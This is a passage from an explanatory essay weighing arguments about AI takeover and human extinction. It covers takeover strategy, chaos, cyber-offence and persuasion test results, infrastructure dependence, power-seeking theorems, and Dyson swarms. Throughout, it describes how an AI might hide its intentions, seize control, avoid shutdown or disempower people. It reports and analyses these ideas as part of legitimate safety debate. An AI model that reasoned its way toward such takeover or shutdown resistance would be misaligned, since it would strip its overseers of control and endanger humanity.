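Critics of the study, who work on existential risk themselves, reply that people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their future subjects. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 7,800 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI might likewise show enough strength to make resistance look pointless. It might also flood the media with its own version of events, or hire people to do what it needed. Once in control, it would have no deadline and could take a century to get rid of humanity by any method it liked.

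In the RAND study, the AI kills people in order to take control. It attacks while humans still run the world, so it must prepare in secret and then act quickly and thoroughly. The critics describe an AI that takes control first and then decides what to do with humans. An isolated community that could outlast a pandemic would not be safe from machines that governed the world and were willing to spend fifty years looking for it.

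Most of the difficulties in the RAND report therefore shrink if the AI is already in control. It no longer has to hide a chemical industry from inspectors, because the inspectors work for it. It still has to replace its human maintainers before it kills them, but it can do so openly. However, it is harder to assume that the AI would have the objective of causing extinction, because humans would no longer threaten it and it would need some other reason to kill them.

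The critics have a good point that taking control may require far fewer deaths than extinction does, but this does not show that an AI could take control. Besides, when the Dutch surrendered, they expected most of their people to survive. A population that expected extermination would have much less reason to surrender, so an AI planning to exterminate people would have to hide its plan until it could no longer lose.

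### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In either order of events, the AI has to carry out its plans in a world that nobody can fully predict. Some events would surprise any planner, no matter how much it thought beforehand. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, demonstrates this with a physicist's version of pinball.

Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. The player launches a ball among them and tries to keep it bouncing from disc to disc for as long as possible. Each disc has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between discs is 5 centimetres.

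Suppose the player's aim is off to one side by a tiny distance e. The ball then strikes the curved edge at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The difference in angle is at least e/R (in radians), and the bounce doubles it, because the ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrived. The ball then crosses the gap to the next disc, drifting away from the intended path as it goes. When it gets there,

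new error ≥ L × 2e/R = 5 × 2e/2 = 5e.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. No player can place the ball more precisely than about the width of an atom, or 10⁻¹⁰ metres, since quantum mechanics would then make its speed less certain. After twelve bounces, an error of that size has grown 5¹² times, or about 244 million times, to 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball heading for the middle of one might miss it completely. After two more bounces the error is 61 centimetres, more than the width of a standard pinball table.

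Extra skill adds very little foresight. By the same formula, a player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about three bounces, and a player who is a million times more precise can foresee fewer than twelve. Nobody has measured such a growth factor for wars or elections, but small accidents can also change their outcomes.

People can still become very good at pinball. AI Impacts explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming again, and sending it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would do better still. If an error of a tenth of a millimetre grew to half a millimetre after one bounce, the player could correct it, and would never have to predict a second bounce. Cyclists stay upright in a similar way. This kind of control requires good observation,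 a way to act and quick reactions, and a computer can react much faster than a government.

Correcting mistakes quickly helps an AI more in holding power than in launching a surprise attack. An AI that already ran the police and the electricity grid could fix problems soon after they appeared. But one that tried to kill everyone while humans could still switch it off might give itself away with its first mistake and never get to correct it. So chaos is a much bigger problem for the AI in RAND's scenarios than for one that already holds power.

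### Humans can use AI too

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the contest to consider is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have powerful AI tools. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other with AIs in every post. They doubt that the second firm would have much of an advantage. AI engineers would be extremely useful to both, but a chief executive has to plan years ahead, and over such periods the world becomes too chaotic for extra intelligence to help much.

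Barak and Edelman support this with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

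The Swedish scores come from people who all think at roughly the same speed, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence that could do a year's planning overnight. One of the essay's readers also pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that there are none. Their more general point, which does not depend on the scores, is that whatever a hostile AI can do, people with AI tools will be far more capable than people without them.

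Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the journalist Timothy Lee, applies the same idea to chess. A person playing against a chess engine can run another copy of it and play the moves it recommends, and should then win about half the time. Lee therefore asks whether the best AI will be dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and rival companies to catch up within months.

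Lee also thinks the book contradicts itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to work out how DNA works and start designing organisms. Lee suspects that living things are too complex for anyone to master by thought alone, and that an AI would have to wait for slow experiments. It would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing were cleverer than the Allied leaders they helped in the Second World War, but the leaders kept the power because it took a government's resources to use the scientists' ideas.

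These are reasonable grounds for doubting that a superintelligence would win at once, but the argument is weakest where it relies on the second-best AI as an adviser. If two companies train their AIs in similar ways, the second-best AI may have the same faults as the best one, including goals that nobody intended. A person who can't follow its reasoning will also struggle to tell good advice from bad. And it may be much worse than the best AI at the one task that matters.

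### Breaking in and talking people round

When RAND published its report, people mostly had to guess how good AIs would become at the abilities it listed. There is now some evidence about two of them, from systems well short of superintelligence.

Hacking is one way to get control of physical systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it is the institute's hardest such test so far, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts without human help. Half of its runs took less than 15.4 hours, and the median cost was $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded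 in all eleven of the runs it finished. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three conditions that helped the models: AISI had switched off the safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders matters most here, because RAND's AI would have to avoid detection. The security firm Irregular had also tested GPT-6 Astra on evasion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 52 percent, against 51 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

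AISI nevertheless thinks its results support the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gave both Astra models. OpenAI applies this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The test is also relevant to Lee's hope for a second-best AI. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a company that relied on it to look for weaknesses would have learned nothing about the routes that its successors found every time. With its own copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company could have found some of those routes for a few hundred dollars and closed them before anyone attacked. Lee's proposal therefore works best if the defenders get a model as good as the attacker's in time to use it.

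Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence helps much with manipulating people, remarking that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little it can achieve. Adults turn out to be easier to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AIs moved them another 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

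The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. They improved slightly, if at all. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it answered almost immediately with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly.

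These people had agreed to take part in a conversation about public policy. Getting them to help with something lethal, or to keep quiet about it for years, would be much harder, and the experiments did not test that. But an AI might not have to tell its helpers what they were helping with, since it could pay them for work that looked ordinary.

### Who keeps the power on

AIs run in data centres, which need people to operate the power stations, repair the cooling, mine the metals and make the chips. The RAND team wrote that if a pandemic killed enough of these people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

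Whether the AI could survive this depends on two lengths of time. The first, S, is how long its machines could keep running after the attack, using only what already exists and with no people to maintain them. The second, B, is how long the machines would need to build an industry that could supply and repair itself. An AI that kills everyone can survive indefinitely only if S is at least as large as B.

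Nobody has reliable figures for S or B. At present S is probably short. A public electricity grid might fail within days or weeks without its operators, although a data centre with its own solar panels and a large store of spare parts might last for years. B is surely much longer, because the machines would have to make everything from copper wire to advanced chips, and today's robots could not do that at all.

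Both figures will change as robots improve. A robot that can repair a power line makes S longer and B shorter, and companies have commercial reasons to build one, so an AI might not need to trick anybody into making its replacement workforce. In a paper on robotics, RAND warned that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from becoming the bodies of hostile AIs. Vermeer and other RAND researchers have also run an exercise four times about a robot insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how players acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to recommend a response. But robots that can fight can't necessarily make chips, and an AI would need a workforce that can before it could do without people.

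An AI would thus have most reason to get rid of humans while they could still switch it off, but at that stage it would also depend on them for electricity and spare parts. Once machines did all that work, it might have little to fear from people. If it cared about anything beyond the next few weeks, it would do better to cooperate until its machines could take over, or to seize control and keep the workers alive. The wait could be long. One reader of Lee's review wondered whether a superintelligence would have to spend a decade fighting for planning permission for its extra power stations, as human developers do.

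Waiting is also risky for the AI, because people might discover its intentions or build a rival with different goals. An AI that expected to lose its chance might attack before it was ready. Such an attack could kill a very large number of people and still fail to cause extinction, because the AI's own machines would stop working before it had found the survivors. An AI whose only goal was human extinction could accept being destroyed in the process, but it would still have to keep running until everyone was dead.

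## Theorems on whether most goals favour taking power

An AI that could hack, persuade people and run its own power stations might still have no interest in harming anyone. RAND's list of requirements included the objective of causing extinction, but the team did not ask how an AI would come to have that objective. Part of the answer may be Bostrom's claim of instrumental convergence, that an AI will probably want power as a means to whatever else it wants. Since 2019 several people have tried to turn this claim into mathematics. They assume we know nothing about the AI's goals, draw goals at random, and ask how often gaining power is the best way to achieve them.

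In the simplest case, an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a single outcome, A. The right door leads to a room with three more doors, which lead to outcomes B, C and D. The agent knows all this and will go to whichever outcome it values most. If the value of each outcome is drawn at random, independently and from the same range, each has a one in four chance of being the best, so the agent will choose the right door three times in four. With n outcomes behind the right door, the chance is n/(n + 1), which is 99 percent when n is 99.

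This agent doesn't value power or having options. If it values B most, it goes right because B is there. But someone who knows nothing about its values can still expect it to choose the right door with a probability of three in four. If A is being switched off, and B, C and D are things the agent could do while switched on, it will avoid being switched off in three cases out of four, even though it doesn't fear death.

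The calculation depends on dividing the future into exactly these four outcomes and giving each a random value. Most of the dispute over the theorems is about whether these assumptions are even roughly true of a real AI.

### Power as average success

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind for much larger worlds. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model for programs that learn from rewards. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. At each step it picks an action, which leads to another state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

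Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by taking an average. If V*(s) is the best total that the agent can collect from state s under a reward function R, then

power of s = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions, of (V*(s) − R(s)).

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the state it is already in. The factor in front converts a total over many steps into a reward per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck forever in one state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

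There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition too. Turner and colleagues take one reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. They then count how many shuffled versions favour each action. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if at least as many shuffled versions favour it as favour any other action, whichever reward function they start from.

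Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player reaches a cherry, or the player reaches an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so most of the assignments favour staying alive.

Turner and colleagues prove that this kind of result holds whenever the futures open to an agent after one action include a copy of those open after another, with different states in the same roles. Under some further conditions, the action that leaves more futures open tends to give more power and to be optimal. This is true at every discount rate, but the real world seldom contains such exact copies. Another of their theorems, which needs less symmetry, covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run and so ignore what happens on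 the way. These agents tend to end up in the part of the world that has more places to settle.

A shutdown state is only one such place, and the agent can't leave it, so most reward functions give this kind of agent a reason to avoid it. In the full game of Pac-Man, walking into the ghost leads to one final screen, while thousands of endings remain possible if the agent walks away. Walking away is therefore the best policy for most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's own score.

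The proofs assume a finite world and an agent that sees all of it and always acts optimally. Turner and colleagues say that real tasks involve hidden information, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, and they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means taking it from others.

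Even in the model used for these theorems, the best action does not always lead to more power. In one small environment, the agent can move to a position with three possible endings or to a position with only two of those three. The position with three endings has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is a longer route to the shared endings. With random rewards, the agent goes there only one time in three.

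### Counting moves, endings and grains of sand

Such results can also hold for agents that aren't perfectly rational. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that it is enough if changing an agent's settings, such as the values it gives to outcomes, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that whenever the settings make the agent choose the ghost, swapping two of the values makes it choose a fruit instead. Then settings that lead to fruit are at least as common as settings that lead to the ghost. If n different swaps work, and no two of them ever produce the same settings, the settings that lead to fruit are at least n times as common.

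A program that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward can meet this condition while still far from optimal. The condition excludes a program that walks into the ghost whatever its settings. Useful AI systems probably meet it, because customers want to give them many different tasks.

But what the agent will do also depends on whether it values the moves themselves or the places they lead. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If the agent gives random values to the moves, it will choose a fatal one four times in five. If it gives random values to the places where it might end up, it will usually climb down the ladder, because a living player can reach many places and a dead one cannot.

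Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this sort of dependence into an objection. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI does things like counting sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in, so we could protect ourselves from power-seeking AIs by telling them about it. If that sounds too easy, it is probably because a sophisticated AI would see one kind of sheep-counting as much like another, and all of it as much like being off. But then the number of states on each side of a choice is not a good guide to what the AI would choose.

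A partial answer is that in Thorstad's diagram, an AI that stays out of Dreamland has only a few other states to visit. A real AI that stayed out could build a dreamland for itself, so it would keep everything Dreamland offers and have many other options.

His other point is harder to answer, because there is no neutral way to count futures. A trillion futures that differ only in the position of one grain of sand could count as a trillion outcomes or as one, depending on whether the agent cares where the grain is. If we give each of these futures its own random value, we have assumed that the agent cares.

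### When power ranks the options and when it doesn't

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a version of the claim that assumes less about the world and about the agent's goals. His agent faces a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses the branch, at others the branch is random, with known probabilities, and every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its own forks, and so determines a "lottery", a list of the probabilities of all the outcomes. The agent gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and follows the strategy with the highest expected utility.

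Tarsney draws the agent's utilities at random. He requires only that the draw favours no outcome over any other, leaves every assignment of utilities possible, and has no chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally. He counts something as a convergent goal if an agent with random utilities leans towards it under every draw that meets these conditions. The lean is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

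For Tarsney, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways, and the strength of the lean depends on which of them we use:

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | Strength of the lean towards X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| every lottery in Y is strictly inside the range of X, so that X leaves room to improve on it whatever the agent wants | Absolute |
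| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too, after we swap the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| every lottery in Y is strictly inside the range of X, after we swap the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

Survival usually fits the definition at the top of the table, because a living agent can always do nothing, which with a little idealisation gives it the same lottery as being dead, and it normally has other choices too. Money, energy or computing power may give an absolute advantage if they improve the agent's chances at everything it might attempt. An agent would accept at least a small risk of something it dislikes to get such an advantage.

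The weak result shows that extra options can be useless. In Tarsney's example, one branch gives the agent a single lottery over three outcomes, and the other gives it a choice of two such lotteries. All three lotteries give outcome 3 a probability of 1/6, but the single lottery makes outcome 1 more likely and outcome 2 less likely than either of the others does. The agent's choice of branch therefore depends only on whether it prefers outcome 1 or outcome 2, and with random utilities each preference is equally likely.

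Most real choices don't fit any of these definitions, because nearly every option closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that a better definition would not fix this, because no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one a random agent will tend to favour.

His proof uses two offers. For example, with ten outcomes, the agent can remove one outcome and get one of the other nine with equal probability. Or it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each.

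An agent that is easy to please might give one outcome a utility of 0 and all the others a utility of 1. Its expected utility is 1 if it strikes out the bad outcome and 11/12 if it boosts a good one, so it prefers to strike one out. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. Its expected utility is 1/9 if it strikes out a bad outcome and 1/4 if it boosts its favourite, so it prefers to boost. The agents want different kinds of power, so to predict which offer a random agent will take, we would have to know how easy such agents usually are to please.

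The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, so most agents will be tempted by a real chance of it unless they already expect to do very well or the attempt would require great sacrifices. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can get absolute power, seeking more power is often dangerous and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts much less there and is most useful for predicting a superintelligence that could win, which is the case that worries the pessimists.

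But one person can have absolute power without leaving anyone else with less. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the rest would agree, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Humans would probably have to compete with an AI that wanted the whole planet, but showing this requires a claim about what the AI wants.

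### Biases and no guarantees

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument the pessimists' assumption that an AI's goals would be random, and asks how far such goals would push it towards catastrophe. For his imagined AI, Sia, each way the world might turn out has a random value, independent of the others. Gallow proves that if Sia has only one decision to make, then for any two acts, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other.

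This may seem to contradict the example with the doors, but it doesn't. B is as likely to beat A as to lose to it, and so are C and D. The best of the four is still on the right three times in four, because there are three chances for something on the right to beat A. Gallow accepts this kind of reasoning and finds three biases in what Sia does:

- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results mixes good and bad ones, so its expected value is usually close to the average. An act with one sure result can be far better or far worse, and the best act available is usually an extreme one.
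- In many decisions Sia leans towards keeping its present desires. Suppose that it will choose outcome *a* if it changes them, and will be free to choose *a* or *b* if it doesn't. Even if Sia also cares about the change itself, there are two ways for keeping its desires to come out best and only one for changing them. If all the values come from the same distribution, the odds are two to one.
- Sia leans towards choices that lead to more choices later, as with the right-hand door.

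*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues against the usual view that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

None of these biases amounts to a drive to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Sia is likely to play, because the roulette leads to more choices. It is also unclear whether killing people would keep more choices open. Humans might switch Sia off, but other agents also create decisions for it to make, so a world without them might offer fewer. An attack on humanity would also leave a lot to chance, because it depends on how people respond.

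Besides, an act can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Somebody who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either. In a one-off decision with n acts available, Gallow can guarantee only that Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act, or one in eight for four acts.

Gallow shows that random goals don't make catastrophe the default, but his random goals differ from most goals we can describe. He draws the value of each world separately, so knowing how much Sia likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes a nearly identical one. An AI that wants paperclips, by contrast, will prefer almost any world with more of them, and it needs metal and energy to make them in any of those worlds. Goals like this give an AI a stronger reason to gather resources than Gallow's model suggests.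 His conclusion also isn't very comforting, since Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

### From useful to catastrophic

Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't going to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Thorstad makes the same distinction, and he adds that an AI might pursue power without pursuing very much of it. He separates three claims:

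- **Goal Realization**: some things, such as power, would make agents with a wide range of goals more likely to achieve them.
- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future in a catastrophic way.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to the similar idea that a state which wants power may spare its competitors because it gives some weight to the welfare of their people.

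Thorstad's example shows that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, but not that an AI would have his scruples. Particular human values keep him from robbing banks, and the dispute is over whether an AI will have anything similar.

He also thinks that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong thing when they show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. An AI that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would have the same reason to stay switched on. Avoiding shutdown therefore helps to explain why people might be unable to stop a dangerous AI, but not why it would be dangerous to begin with. This is mostly right, but an AI that won't let its owners switch it off has already taken one kind of power from them, even if it is a long way from ruling the world.

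Thorstad's last objection is to the shuffling. Suppose he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he gives these outcomes the values 1, −100, −150 and −500. If we shuffle the four numbers in every possible way, helping her gets the highest value in only a quarter of the versions, and a crime gets it in the rest, as in the example with the doors. The real Thorstad would still help her, because he acts on the values he has, and he didn't get them by a process that could just as easily have given him the others.

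### Goals without maximising

The agents in most of these proofs always do whatever scores highest. Grace argues that a system can push towards a goal without behaving anything like this. Her range of goal-directed systems starts with a thermostat. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. A system much further along takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees, and so rebuilds your house, funds research, influences your culture and founds a mining empire.

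At the extreme, almost any goal leads to conflict. A person who wants everything to be red and a person who wants everything to be a cube could both be satisfied with a world of red cubes, but they come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects.

Grace thinks many useful systems could stay well short of this. She imagines a robot that runs on a huge set of fixed rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways to make the house tidier, and its rules would never lead it to think about improving itself. Customers might prefer such systems if maximisers do damage whenever somebody specifies their goals slightly wrong, just as employers often prefer people who follow the rules to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. But customers also have a reason to buy a system that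 can work out its own strategy, because it saves them the work.

One common argument is that an agent with inconsistent preferences will notice that they leave it worse off and revise them until it is a maximiser. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict over oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. Its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most repairs would go better, but nobody knows whether a real system would become consistent, or how quickly.

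Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already deals with her objections, or that a slight change to the argument removes them. A robot that follows fixed rules is the wrong comparison, at least for a contest with humanity, because the inability to plan around opponents that would make it harmless would also prevent it from winning. An AI that could overcome the obstacles in the RAND report would have to find routes that nobody had shown it. That makes it more like the mining empire, although it could still have limits on what it wants or is willing to do.

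### Goals that come from training

Developers train an AI, test it and train it again rather than choosing its goals at random, so the three-in-four figure is not the probability that a real AI will seek power. Turner and colleagues do not present it as one. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which makes some of the shuffled versions more likely than others. Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained system's goals may not match the reward function its developers used.

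Training can change the odds in either direction. Suppose it makes A, the outcome behind the left door, 27 times as likely to be the agent's favourite as each of the other three. The chance that the agent goes right then falls from 75 percent to 10 percent. If training instead favours B, one of the outcomes behind the right door, by the same factor, the chance rises to about 97 percent. So if we know that the goals are not random, we should stop using the 75 percent figure, but we can't replace it until we know what the training favours.

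Thorstad thinks it favours decency, at least in systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone on Earth tumours so it could run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He accepts that simpler systems have learned absurd goals. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests, but any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

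This is some evidence that language models understand what people want. It is weaker evidence about what they would do, because a system can know that people object to something and do it anyway. Bostrom made a similar point about moral knowledge. Tests of how real agents behave are more direct evidence of what they would do than their answers to questions. There is also reason to expect training to favour power, because companies want AI that can finish long, difficult jobs, and more money, more access and more time before being switched off often help with such jobs. If training rewards success, it may reward a habit of acquiring these things, even in a system whose final goal looks harmless.

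As Thorstad says, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two much worse kinds of misalignment. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", it wants something else so much that the harm to people can't outweigh it.

A simple inequality shows how these possibilities fit together with Tarsney's point about absolute power. Let *s* be the utility that the AI expects if it carries on as it is, and *w* the utility of controlling everything, before counting any harm to people. Let *h* be the amount it subtracts for that harm. If it has a probability *p* of succeeding, and failure is worth 0, it will try to take control when

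p × (w − h) > s.

If *w* is 1 and the AI is indifferent to people, so that *h* is 0, it will try whenever *p* is greater than *s*. An AI that is easy to please and already expects 0.9 will try only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, while one that is hard to please and expects only 0.01 will try at any chance above 1 percent.

For a superintelligence that is almost sure to win, *p* is close to 1, so the risk of losing no longer holds it back. It will refrain only if *h* is at least *w* − *s*, its gain from taking control. For the AI that already has 0.9, a fairly mild concern for people is enough, since *h* need only be 0.1. The AI that has 0.01 must care about people almost as much as about everything else it wants.

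Thorstad doesn't rob banks because his own *h* is large. We can't derive an AI's *h* from the theorems. As Tarsney points out, somebody who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think it as likely to want power for its own sake as to be averse to it. An AI's *h* will depend on its training, and nobody has yet shown whether training will make *h* large enough to deter a superintelligence from taking over. If *h* is 0 and victory is certain, the AI will leave humans in control only if it would gain nothing by taking over, as might be true of an agent with very limited goals.

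## Would an indifferent AI leave Earth its sunlight?

Many people think a superintelligence would gain nothing by taking over the Earth, because almost all the matter and energy it could use is elsewhere. They expect it to leave, or to pursue its goals without noticing us.

Željko Švedić, a Croatian technology entrepreneur, argued in a 2015 blog post that a superintelligent AI would leave humanity alone. According to World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), he expects such an AI to head deep into the Arctic and from there to the stars. A news report about the post on cur.at compares us to insects, arguing that only a psychopath goes outdoors to kill a lot of bugs and that something far cleverer than us would likewise have no reason to bother with people.

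The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber told the consultancy BCG that most beings are interested mainly in others like themselves, because they can work or compete with them. He said that politicians watch other politicians, frogs care about other frogs, and superintelligent AIs will care about other superintelligent AIs. He added that we are smarter than ants but aren't going to kill them all. Boing Boing's *could advanced ai turn us into eyelash mites* (2025) reports that the novelist Neal Stephenson goes further and imagines that some AIs will be like dragonflies, which do not know that we exist.

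Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, has a better argument, because it doesn't depend on how people treat insects. He asks why an AI would risk a fight with eight billion people over "one inhabited rock" when nearly everything else within reach is empty. He adds that an AI able to invent the means to defeat every government might also invent a way to avoid the conflict. That is fair, but an AI that goes to the asteroids doesn't have to give up the Earth, because it is software and can copy itself to do both.

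The comparison with insects isn't very reassuring either. World of Weird Things points out that you might destroy a beehive or two while building a launch pad. You would have nothing against the bees, and you would remove no more of them than you had to. How many bees die therefore depends on the size of the launch pad, and Schmidhuber expects a very big one. In a speech covered by TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he observed that less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches Earth and the rest escapes us. "It's not going to stay like that," he said. (In a later interview, which VoiceRank summarises, he also predicted that AIs would want to protect life because their own origins would fascinate them. An AI like that would not be indifferent.)

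### Fuel, sunlight and rivals

In 2023 Soares gave three reasons why an AI indifferent to people would still kill them. It could use the energy in living things, it could use the Sun, and it would not want humans to build a second superintelligence.

Living things contain little energy compared with sunlight. Soares recalled, without checking, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Even if that were true of the whole planet, burning all life on Earth would yield only about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days. The Sun's total output reaches that amount in about 0.0004 seconds.

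Soares replies that the AI can use both the forests and the Sun, and that it will burn the forests if they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. The Earth would also be most useful early on, before the AI had built much in space. The If Anyone Builds It article *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* suggests that the AI could boil off the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's matter into probes. The longer the AI waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because the universe is expanding.

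However, Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually get by well under a billionth.

Soares's argument about the Sun involves a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical mass of solar collectors that captures nearly all of the Sun's light. This would be fatal even without an attack on Earth. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how to build a swarm by taking Mercury apart. Construction would take 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four, because each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next. People on Earth would notice very little for about 27 years, then lose almost all their sunlight.

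### The price of a hole

The obvious reply is that the AI could leave a hole in the swarm for us. Earth has a radius R of about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and is d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres from the Sun. By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², so its share is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

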